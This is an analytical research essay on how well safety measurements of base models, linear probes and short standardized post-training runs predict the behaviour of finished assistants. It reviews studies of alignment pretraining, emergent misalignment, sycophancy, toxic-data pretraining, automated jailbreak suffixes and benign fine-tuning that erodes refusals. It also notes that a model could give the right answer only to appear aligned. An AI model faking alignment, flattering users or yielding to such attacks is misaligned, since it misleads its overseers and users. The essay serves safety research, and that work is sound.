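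A developer also can't apply a single discount to every base score, because the retained effect for aligned documents varies from 0.28 to 0.81 depending on when the model was trained on them and which system prompt the assistant has. Recency may be part of the reason. A base model's answers might depend heavily on its most recent training data, and after post-training the synthetic documents are no longer the most recent.

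Late insertion is still attractive for trials because it takes so little compute. A billion tokens is about 0.2% of the full base run, or under 40 GPU-hours, and every candidate can start from the same finished base model. A developer could use such trials to find out whether a set of documents works at all. The base scores would be a poor guide to whether the final model's training should include the documents from the start. Because the trials are so small, the developer can also fine-tune each candidate before comparing them.

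### Further training and other tests

Some researchers expect later training to weaken the effects of post-training and move models back towards what they learned in pretraining, a tendency known as alignment elasticity. If they are right, a base score could predict the assistant's behaviour after a customer has fine-tuned it, even if the score did not predict its behaviour at release.

Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training and did not drift back to the rates of their base models. In this setting too, the score after post-training was a better forecast than the base model's score. The training was long but harmless, and did not include any attempt to undo the models' safety.

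The results were different when the team fine-tuned the four main models on subtly dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, giving replies that favoured censorship or crime, and no version of the pretraining data consistently protected better than the others. A base misalignment rate of 9% therefore did not indicate that a model would resist this kind of harmful fine-tuning.

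A base model's results also depend on the choice of test. Tice and colleagues gave the models a personality questionnaire with 8,000 multiple-choice items, some measuring Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The filtered base model scored worse on these traits than the unfiltered one, although it had done better on the dilemmas. The team's explanation is that a model that has read almost nothing about AI has little idea how an AI system should behave, so its answers are closer to random. Post-training removed most of the personality differences between the models but kept most of the improvement that the aligned documents had produced on the dilemmas.

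### How much weight the experiment can bear

The most obvious objection is that Tice and colleagues made the training documents from the test questions, so a model that has read thousands of accounts of an AI doing the right thing in a situation may simply recall what the AI did. The team also used textbook questions, for which no documents existed, and the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. This is good but limited evidence against the objection, because a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same style and about overlapping risks.

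Another of the team's experiments suggests that similarity between the documents and the test matters. They tried two collections of stories in which an AI or another unfamiliar being behaves admirably, usually in situations unlike those in the test. The stories helped much less than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted documents' resemblance to the test may be the main reason, though they also point out that stories spend many words on plot and scenery. If resemblance is the main reason, a base score of 9% is better evidence of which subjects the documents cover than of the assistant's general character.

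The scenarios are also very simple: each is a single question with two answers, and the model never has to do anything. Tice and colleagues say that models of this size could not handle long tasks with tools, and that they preferred to use their computing budget to test more versions of the pretraining data. They checked the questions with a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time as an HHH assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The models they had deliberately made misaligned with bad advice also scored much worse than before. These results suggest that the questions have recognizable right answers and that the test responds to misalignment. But a model that can identify the right answer can give it just to appear aligned, and a two-option quiz would not catch that. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining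 generalize?* examines the question in larger models and more realistic tasks.

Some of the results may also be due to chance, because the team trained each model only once. Their error margins of a point or two reflect only the differences between prompt formats. They cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable from one random seed to another. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of the aligned documents, but it could easily explain the two-point difference between adding documents throughout and adding them at the end, and perhaps some of the reversal, which rests on a single run.

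The post-training may also have preserved more of the differences between the models than is usual. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples came from safety datasets, which deal mainly with refusals and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). As Tice and colleagues point out, these datasets did not target the deception and power-seeking in the test. The finished Olmo 3 7B, with its developer's own pretraining and post-training, had a misalignment rate of 13.6% with the "AI assistant" prompt, almost as low as the 12.4% of the model with aligned documents, so different training can evidently produce a similar result. The retained effects are therefore specific to this post-training, and they might well be smaller for a developer who trains directly against the behaviours in the test.

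### Behaviour that first appears in post-training

The base models in these experiments gave different answers, so they could be compared. But some kinds of behaviour may be almost invisible before post-training.

Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user at the expense of the truth, is an example. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue could be a user's remark that a wrong answer seemed right, an irrelevant fact, a worked example with a mistake in it, or a fake earlier reply by the assistant. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested.

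The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. In three of the other families, the base model switched between 1% and 4% as often as its post-trained counterpart. A test of these four base models would have found almost no switching. Their internal activations also held only weak traces of the cues.

A base model can only switch away from an answer it got right, so raw counts exaggerate the contrast if it knows fewer of the answers. For Olmo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report how often the model switched on questions it could answer. This rate was 5.3% for the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and no later stage of post-training changed it as much. The tests covered only one-letter answers without reasoning, so the rates may differ for models that reason before they reply.

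Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception. Its base version switched about 5,580 times, compared with about 3,680 for the post-trained version. Its developer had used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to this result, though they could not test the idea. If they are right, tests on base models may become more informative as pretraining data includes more assistant-written text, though it would also become harder to say what counts as a base model.

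Desirable behaviour can also be missing from the base model. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that the preference for harmless over harmful tasks was small or close to zero in base models. It emerged through post-training in several model families and was stronger in larger models.

These two studies show that a low rate of bad behaviour in a base model is weak evidence about the later assistant. If every candidate model switches its answer only a handful of times, a developer has no basis for ranking them, and they could still differ greatly after a few billion tokens of fine-tuning. Neither study compared different pretraining data, so they don't show that a pretraining intervention against sycophancy would fail, or that its effect would be undetectable in the base model.

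## Can probes and intermediate checkpoints give an earlier warning?

A base model may carry traces of a tendency that it rarely acts on, and testing only its answers would miss them. Researchers can search for these traces by training small classifiers, called linear probes, on the model's activations. Probes have had one clear success as an early measure. In an experiment with toxic training data, probe results correctly predicted which model would be easier to correct later, while the base models' output suggested the other one. In a different experiment, though, better probe scores were not associated with safer behaviour. Also, most attempts to forecast behaviour from activations study the effects of fine-tuning data, not pretraining data.

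### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a checkpoint distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The tester collects labelled examples of both, runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. In a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, this gives a list h of 3,584 numbers per example. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds one weight for each number (together called w) and a constant b, so that

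p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. Only w and b change during this training, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an example lies.

The tester then evaluates the probe on new examples. Accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. Many studies instead use AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

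A probe's result depends on the dataset, the layer and the model's size, as well as on the model's safety. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models and found that many public safety datasets are too easy because the wording alone reveals the label. They built pairs of examples that differ only in the deciding words, such as a true statement that a man served in the United States Army and a false one that he served in the Marine Corps. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best layer for judging truth was always 64% to 80% of the way through the network. With a more elaborate probe that uses every layer, each doubling of model size cut the error (1 − AUROC) by about 14%.

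A developer comparing probe scores for two candidates should use the same examples, number of labels and method of choosing the layer for both. Even then, the more capable model may get the better score regardless of how it tends to behave.

### Having information and acting on it

A high probe score shows that a simple classifier can extract some information from the model's activations. The model may not use that information when it generates its next word. A model also needs to recognize insults both to avoid them and to write convincing ones. In this respect, a harm probe is closer to a test of knowledge than of disposition.

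To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can change its activations and see whether its answers change. Gupta and colleagues did this in their study of sycophancy and other reactions to misleading cues. They took a post-trained model's average activations on questions where it gave in to a cue and subtracted its average on questions where it resisted. This gave them a direction, like the one a probe learns. On datasets not used to find it, the direction separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Pushing the activations away from this direction removed 7% to 20% of the errors caused by the cues, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The models were evidently using this information, although most of the errors remained.

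Probes trained on a base model often still work after post-training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models and applied them to two kinds of successor, a distilled reasoning model and an instruction-tuned chat model. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as they had on the base models, even though the further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. But in one test set, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. And a model that still recognizes a harmful request after post-training won't necessarily refuse it.

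### Toxic data that made models easier to correct

The best case for probes comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the full training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share, with different random seeds.

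Li and colleagues expected toxic data to help because a network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Concepts therefore share directions, and a rare one may overlap heavily with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the training data, pushing a model's activations away from it might damage other abilities. The team first tested this idea in a toy network that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions. An underrepresented feature's direction overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew.

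The experiment on the real models used 8,960 short texts that people had rated as toxic or not. Each attention head (one of the parallel units within a layer) had its own probe, trained on four fifths of the texts and scored on the rest. On average, the probes were about a percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one. More importantly, the model with toxic data had more heads with particularly accurate probes.

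The base models' behaviour suggested the opposite, since adding 4chan text made their output more toxic, up to a share of 20%. Li and colleagues then tried to correct the models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, a prompt asking for respectful output, and steering. Steering shifts the activations of the 30 heads with the best probes away from toxicity while the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data, on two sets of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is less toxic.

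| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model that looked worse before correction did better after every one of them. With DPO, the retained effect on ToxiGen is

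(38.9 − 27.5) / (41.4 − 49.5) = −1.4,

so the sign reversed and the difference grew. With supervised fine-tuning it is only −0.2. Across the five models with toxic shares from 0% to 20%, ranking by base toxicity gets just two of the ten pairs right after DPO, well below what guessing would achieve.

This is a much better result for the probes, but the test was easy because Li and colleagues compared probe accuracy only between the 0% and 25% models. With steering, the 25% model was less toxic than the clean one, but the 10% model was the least toxic. It's not clear that probe accuracy would have identified it as the best. When the team asked the base models whether a text was toxic, the models' accuracy kept improving as the share of toxic training text rose. If probe accuracy follows the same pattern, a developer who relied on it would have added too much toxic text.

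Steering is also tied to the probes by design, because it acts on the heads where they are most accurate. The DPO result is stronger evidence because DPO doesn't use probes. Strong steering also raised the loss on ordinary web text, from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 10% model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. Weak steering barely changed the loss in either.

The benefit was smaller against deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues used an automated method to find prompts that would get the models to produce harmful text. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%.

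### Better separation without safer behaviour

Better probe scores did not always mean safer behaviour in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, which compares models that began the same interventions at different points in pretraining. Its probes used the models' activations to separate web text that GPT-4o-mini had rated safe from text it had rated unsafe. The earlier a model had begun the interventions, the better the separation. The effect was slight without tags on harmful text and clearer with them, and it appeared both before and after instruction tuning. A developer who chose a start time by probe score would therefore have started the interventions at the beginning of pretraining, although a later start was often safer under ordinary sampling.

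That choice would have been right for a developer using SafeBeam, which generates several continuations in parallel and drops those where the model predicts that the harmful-content tag will come next. With SafeBeam, the models with the earliest start were the safest. This makes sense because SafeBeam works only if the model associates the tag with harmful text, which is close to what the probe measures. In ordinary sampling, the model can represent a continuation as harmful and still produce it. A probe score may therefore be more useful to developers who plan to control the finished model through its activations or tags, as with steering or SafeBeam.

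Models with an earlier start had also seen more tagged and rewritten harmful text by the end of pretraining, which may partly explain why they separated the two kinds of text better.

### Predicting later answers from earlier activations

Two other studies used activations to predict what a model would do after further training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned post-trained Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on insecure code or risky financial advice. This training causes broad but uneven misalignment, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could predict which questions would get harmful answers.

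They ran each test question through the model before this fine-tuning and recorded its activations. To reduce the size of this data, they projected the activations onto 150 random directions and squared the results. They used those 150 numbers in a regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to that question would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. They did the same with activations from the matching base model.

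The predictions had an R² of 0.27 to 0.48 with the base model's activations and 0.22 to 0.52 with the post-trained model's. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the researchers shuffled the scores 200 times and repeated the analysis, R² was slightly below zero, so the result was very unlikely to be chance. On 1,414 everyday questions, the typical error fell from about 26 points to about 20.

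The base model's own answers were less informative. Their harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with the fine-tuned models' scores on the same questions, or an R² of roughly 0.09. This is some evidence that activations can reveal more than behaviour does, but the comparison favours the activations. The regression was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions before predicting its scores on the rest, so a developer could not use it to forecast the results before fine-tuning.

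The regression also predicts differences between questions within one model. A question about weapons may be more likely to get a harmful answer than one about gardening, whichever model is answering. Activations contain information about the topic, so the regression could be relying on that, and the shuffling does not rule this out. A developer choosing between two pretraining datasets needs to know which model will be worse overall, and the study did not test that.

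Gupta and colleagues took more care to separate the content of a question from the tendency they were studying. Their base models hardly ever gave in to misleading cues, so they labelled each prompt by whether the post-trained model gave in or resisted. They then tested whether the base model's activations on the same prompts separated the two groups. The questions where the post-trained model gave in might simply be harder, so they repeated the test with the cues removed. Only the difference between the two AUROCs counts as evidence that the base model represents the cue in a relevant way.

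In four of the five model families, that difference was only 0.01 to 0.09, and in one of them, Mistral, it was indistinguishable from zero. In the fifth, Qwen, whose base model already gave in often, it was slightly negative. In the post-trained models, the direction beat a random one by 0.20 to 0.31. The directions in the base and post-trained models also had little in common. Their average cosine similarity was 0.04 to 0.10 in the four families, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

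The one partial exception was the cue in which a user suggests an answer, where the base activations reached an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.54 with the cue removed. The other five cues in this comparison averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. Probes on a base model might therefore give a weak warning of the most familiar kind of sycophancy, but almost no warning of the others.

The signal was much clearer after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. In Olmo 2, the direction had an AUROC of 0.755 at that stage and 0.759 in the finished model, and the two directions were very similar (cosine 0.83). In this one model family at least, a tester could have found nearly the same internal signal right after supervised fine-tuning, without waiting for the later stages.

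### Forecasting from the training data

Another approach is to examine the data before a model trains on it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, has developed a way to do this for preference training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* and test it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and the preference data for Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) says the researchers relied on its open data, training recipes and evaluations, which let them change one part of the process at a time.

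They first ran supervised fine-tuning on the model, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. The autoencoder represents the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for a recognizable concept, such as a refusal or a religious topic. They grouped related features, ran the preference data through the model, and identified which groups were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They predicted that the model would express the concepts in those groups more often after DPO.

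To check the forecasts, the team ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The forecasts matched the actual changes with an R² of 0.9. For forecasts specific to certain kinds of prompt, the R² fell to 0.58. The team thinks this is because many of those prompts are so rare, often about 0.1% of the data, that training on them has little noticeable effect.

After DPO, the model complied with more harmful requests. The preference data included pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request framed as fiction and the rejected answer refused. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that preference training also increased the rate of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and Think versions of the official Olmo 3 7B models.

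The forecasts can also uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes an increase in sycophancy confined to nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, while general sycophancy tests showed almost no change. Training on a corrected dataset restored the refusals for the fictional framings and kept most of the gains in general performance. The corrections did not fully remove the physics sycophancy.

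Not all such forecasts are this accurate. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested a different method on fine-tuning data that gave Qwen 2.5 32B a hidden preference for pandas. The method predicted that the preference would show up 23% of the time, but the actual rate was 63%. It did get the direction of the change right, and on a smaller Qwen model the forecast took less than a fifth of the GPU time of the fine-tuning itself.

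These methods forecast the effect of post-training data on a given model. A developer testing a pretraining intervention instead needs to forecast how different models will respond to post-training that may be the same for all of them. Goodfire plans to extend its method to midtraining. Extending it to pretraining could be harder, because the method describes data in terms of concepts the model already represents, and a model early in pretraining may not have formed many of them.

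### Following models through pretraining

Public checkpoints should make it possible to see when a safety-related distinction first appears and whether it predicts anything about the finished assistant. Studies that do this seem to be rare. Wu and Wei come close with a probe for whether a statement is true, which they trained at several points in the pretraining of Olmo 3. These are its errors with a million labels:

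| Checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining (10,000 or 15,000 steps) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of main pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

The errors fell throughout, and nearly all the improvement from post-training came during supervised fine-tuning. But Wu and Wei did not measure whether the models became more honest. Their dataset contains true and false statements about topics such as birthplaces and political parties, so the probe may have improved only because the models had learned more facts.

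Probe accuracy can also level off while a model is still changing, so a developer who relied on accuracy alone might wrongly conclude that further pretraining would add nothing. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) proposes an additional measure for such cases and tests it on Olmo checkpoints, including 37 from the first 36,000 training steps of a 1-billion-parameter model.

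Behavioural measurements have a slightly better record than probes as an early warning, since Korbak and colleagues tracked toxicity during pretraining and Tice and colleagues tracked misalignment during midtraining. To test probes directly, researchers would train several models on different pretraining data, probe each at the same checkpoints and then post-train them all. The study of when to start interventions comes closest, as it probed its models and measured their behaviour both before and after instruction tuning.

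## How can candidates be compared with a short, fixed post-training run?

In Olmo 2, supervised fine-tuning alone brought out most of the sycophancy that was nearly absent from the base model. A developer can therefore give every candidate the same brief post-training run, called standardized post-training, and then test the resulting assistants. Because the run is the same, differences between the assistants should come from pretraining or from chance. These runs also take little compute. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues needed about 16 GPU-hours to fine-tune a model with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with roughly 5,000 to pretrain it.

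The main difficulty is that safety training during the run can teach nearly all the candidates to refuse nearly all harmful requests, which hides real differences between them. In several studies, further training on harmless data revealed these differences.

### What has to stay the same

The developer trains every candidate on the same example conversations in the same order, with the same learning rate, batch size, number of steps and chat format, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. The system prompt, the sampling settings and the judge that scores the answers should also be the same for every candidate. After this training, all the candidates can answer questions without sample conversations in the prompt, which would influence their answers. The training also removes much of the advantage of a candidate whose pretraining data happened to include more chat-like text.

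The best evidence for this levelling effect comes from tests of ability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that one family of models can look better than another merely because it trained on more data resembling the test, and proposed fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains from a version that uses reinforcement learning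 and needs no training data.

This result may not carry over to safety. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a single factor explained 86% of the variation in their scores after fine-tuning. That factor rises with pretraining compute. Candidates in a safety comparison are the same size and share nearly all their training data, so no such factor would keep their ranking stable. Equal preparation can also remove the effect the developer wants to measure. A model pretrained on many refusals is better prepared for a test of refusals, which was the purpose of adding them. If the developer then trains every candidate to refuse, that advantage may disappear.

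Identical settings can also favour one candidate, since a learning rate that suits one model may be too high for another. Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each model and kept the one that did best on held-out questions, so the search was the same for every model but the chosen rate could differ. A safety team could do the same, provided it chose the learning rate by general helpfulness rather than by the safety score it was about to compare.

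The chat format can also distort scores. The Olmo team tried midtraining on data that contained the special markers used to separate speakers' turns. The base model then kept producing the markers in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49% to zero, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. An intervention that uses chat-formatted documents could change a safety score in the same way.

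Some interventions only work if post-training or testing is adapted to them. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the base model learns to write regular reflections on whether a text is safe. To test how well this lasts, the researchers fine-tuned their models on new data mixed with about 30 examples from each model's own supervised fine-tuning set. They also ended each of the reflecting model's test prompts with a marker that starts a reflection. After benign fine-tuning, this model's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model complies with) was close to zero. The marker may account for part of that, so the test evaluates the intervention as a whole, not just the pretraining data.

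### How the Olmo team chose midtraining data

The Olmo team used short runs to select data for abilities such as mathematics and coding. It screened individual datasets with what it calls microanneals. In a typical one, the team trained a model on 5 billion tokens of the new dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Promising datasets went into a full mix of 100 billion tokens. The team trained a model on that mix, gave it a quick round of instruction tuning and ran some of the tests it uses for finished assistants. These are the average scores from three of the five rounds:

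| Midtraining mix | Base model tests | Assistant tests after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 49.7 | 35.2 |
| Round 3 | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Round 5 | 53.1 | 37.3 |

The mixes rank in the same order on the base scores and the assistant scores, but the one-point gain from round 1 to round 3 almost vanished after fine-tuning. The two columns come from different tests, so their ratio does not measure how much of the effect remained after fine-tuning.

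A one-point gain would be hard to trust, because changing only the random seed can shift scores by about that much. The team midtrained its 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same mix with different seeds. The two runs averaged 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and 38.4 and 39.3 in coding.

### The same models at three stages

The clearest case for a third stage of testing comes from *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on ordinary web data and on several safer versions of it. For the safer versions, they rephrased moderately harmful pages and turned the most harmful ones into refusals and then into articles of moral education. They also trained some models on harmful text with a warning tag inserted at random points.

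Maini and colleagues then instruction-tuned all the models on a large set of general conversations and two safety datasets. They included the safety data to find out whether safer pretraining adds anything to the safety training that developers already do. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, which is unrelated to safety.

They measured attack success rates at each stage. For the base models, they rewrote harmful requests as the beginnings of texts to complete. The later tests used ordinary requests from four public collections.

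| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction tuning with safety data | near zero | near zero |
| After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 8.4% |

A developer who tested only after instruction tuning would have concluded that safety pretraining made no difference. "Near zero" may understate the standard model's rate, since the paper also describes it as nearly quadrupling after the mathematics training, which implies it started at around 10%. Either way, the base scores predicted the final scores better than the scores after instruction tuning did.

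The team used the final stage to compare its interventions with one another:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone did slightly worse than doing nothing. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference could also be chance, but the drop from 38.8% to 20.0% is much harder to attribute to chance.

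The models with warning tags had slightly different post-training from the others, because the team added some tagged examples to their instruction data. These examples could have produced the improvement. To test this, the team also gave tagged examples to a model with ordinary pretraining, and its attack success rate was about 30% after the mathematics training. Any developer who has to adapt the recipe to one candidate should run this kind of control.

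The result of the final stage could be a direct forecast, because customers do fine-tune models on harmless data and would then get a less safe assistant. It could also expose differences that safety training has covered up, even if nobody will ever fine-tune the product. This second interpretation is more speculative because it assumes that the differences exposed by mathematics training would also matter in other circumstances, such as when someone attacks the model.

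Benign fine-tuning doesn't affect every behaviour this way. Tice and colleagues' assistants, for example, mostly kept their misalignment rates on the dilemmas. So although refusals seem to wear off quickly, a developer studying deception or power-seeking may learn little from this stage.

### When the best starting point changes

Sam and colleagues used the same kind of recipe to compare start times. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and began the interventions at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Each model trained only on safe data until its interventions began. A fourth model trained only on safe data throughout and never got the interventions. They ran the comparison with the full set of interventions and again without the warning tags.

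The post-training used the same conversation and safety datasets as *Safety Pretraining*. Each model was trained on them once, in batches of four examples, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00002 and then declined. Each was then trained once on GSM8K at the same learning rate. The team tested the models at all three stages, both with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, which drops continuations likely to lead to a warning tag.

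| Stage | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |

With SafeBeam, a developer could have picked the best start time from the base model alone. With ordinary sampling, a start in the middle of pretraining worked best for both the base models and the instruction-tuned models, but the best start after the mathematics training is less clear. The caption of the relevant figure gives it as 0% or 20%, the description of the results as roughly 20%, and the summary that follows as 20% or 60%. Only 20% fits all three, so it is the safest choice for a developer using ordinary sampling. It is much less certain whether 60% is better or worse than 0% after benign fine-tuning.

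The ranking also depends on whether someone attacks the model. For each model, an automated search found a string of characters that made the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. With ordinary sampling, the start time did not noticeably affect how often these attacks worked. With SafeBeam, models whose interventions began at 20% or 60% resisted the attacks much better than the model whose interventions began at 0%, although 0% was best at all three stages without an attack.

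The models with earlier interventions complied with harmless requests slightly more often, so caution about such requests does not explain the results for ordinary sampling. General ability didn't differ much between the models, with average scores on seven benchmarks ranging from 35.6% to 37.2%. The model whose intervention started at 0% scored highest.

The experiment varies the dose of the interventions along with their start time. A model that starts them at 0% of pretraining gets them for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% gets them for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more intervention tokens did not consistently produce safer models. This rules out a bigger dose always being better, but a medium dose might be best regardless of when it comes. A developer can separate the two effects by comparing models that see the same number of intervention tokens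 over different stretches of pretraining.

They also had no model trained on unfiltered data, so their results can rank the start times but can't show how much of the benefit over ordinary pretraining survives each stage.

### Differences hidden near zero

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) gives exact figures for what happens when safety training pushes every candidate close to zero. The study used distillation to try to pass the benefits of safety pretraining on to other models. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token, using texts that either the teacher or the student wrote. The teacher was SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues had released, and one of the students was SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size.

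The team compared the models after the same safety post-training, then again after one pass through GSM8K. The attack success rates are averages over four sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM (safety pretraining) | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| SmolLM2 (standard pretraining) | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| SmolLM2, taught by a model with safety post-training only | 1.78% | 15.82% |
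| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on the teacher's texts | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on its own texts | 0.16% | 5.16% |

Leaving out the tie for first place, the early scores ordered seven of the nine pairs correctly. But the two students of SafeLM were only 0.15 points apart before the mathematics training and ten points apart after it. The student that learned from the teacher's texts also looked better than the untaught SmolLM2 before the training and slightly worse after it. By a rough calculation, each of the later averages has a sampling error of about two points, which could explain this reversal but not the ten-point difference.

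The reversal was larger in Llama 3.2 3B, a student from another family. Its attack success rate rose from 0.55% to 18.74% with ordinary safety post-training, and from 1.70% to 11.57% with distillation from SafeLM. The early difference was about 7 harmful answers versus 13, out of roughly 1,000 requests. When counts are this low, a developer should treat the candidates as tied.

Something similar can happen with dangerous knowledge. Shang and colleagues tried two ways of removing knowledge of the biology in the WMDP exam from a model. Unlearning lowered its cloze score to 28.1%, while distillation from a *Deep Ignorance* model with filtered training data lowered it to 31.3%. After training on GSM8K, which contains no biology, the unlearned model's score rose to 36.3% and the distilled model's to 32.0%. Almost all of the recovery came in the first pass through the data.

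SafeLM's excellent result needs some qualification because SmolLM2 is not a matched control. SafeLM averaged 27% on four ability tests and SmolLM2 averaged 48%, which Shang and colleagues take as a sign that safety pretraining may reduce general ability. Maini and colleagues' earlier experiment doesn't support that explanation. Their control, trained on ordinary data with the same setup as SafeLM, scored 27.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That is close to SafeLM's 26.6% and far below SmolLM2's 49.6%. Some other difference in the released SmolLM2, such as longer pretraining, probably explains most of the gap in ability and may explain some of the gap in safety.

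Absolute figures don't transfer between studies either. After training on GSM8K, SafeLM had an attack success rate of about 8% in one study and 0.8% in the other, on the same four collections of requests. Details such as the learning rate and sampling method can evidently change the rate greatly, so a developer should compare candidates only within one experiment.

### Choosing the recipe

A developer has to decide whether the standardized run should include safety data. Including it makes the resulting model closer to a real product and shows whether the pretraining intervention adds anything to ordinary safety training. But the candidates' scores may all end up near zero, which would make them hard to compare. The safety data could also favour a candidate whose pretraining documents resemble it, such as one trained on thousands of polite refusals.

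Differences between the candidates are easier to see and attribute to pretraining when the post-training run has no safety data. But nobody would release the resulting assistant, and a little safety training might remove even a large difference. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so I would run it both with and without safety data. If a candidate does better only without safety data, its benefit probably duplicates what post-training already does. If it does better only after safety training followed by benign fine-tuning, it may be making the safety training last longer.

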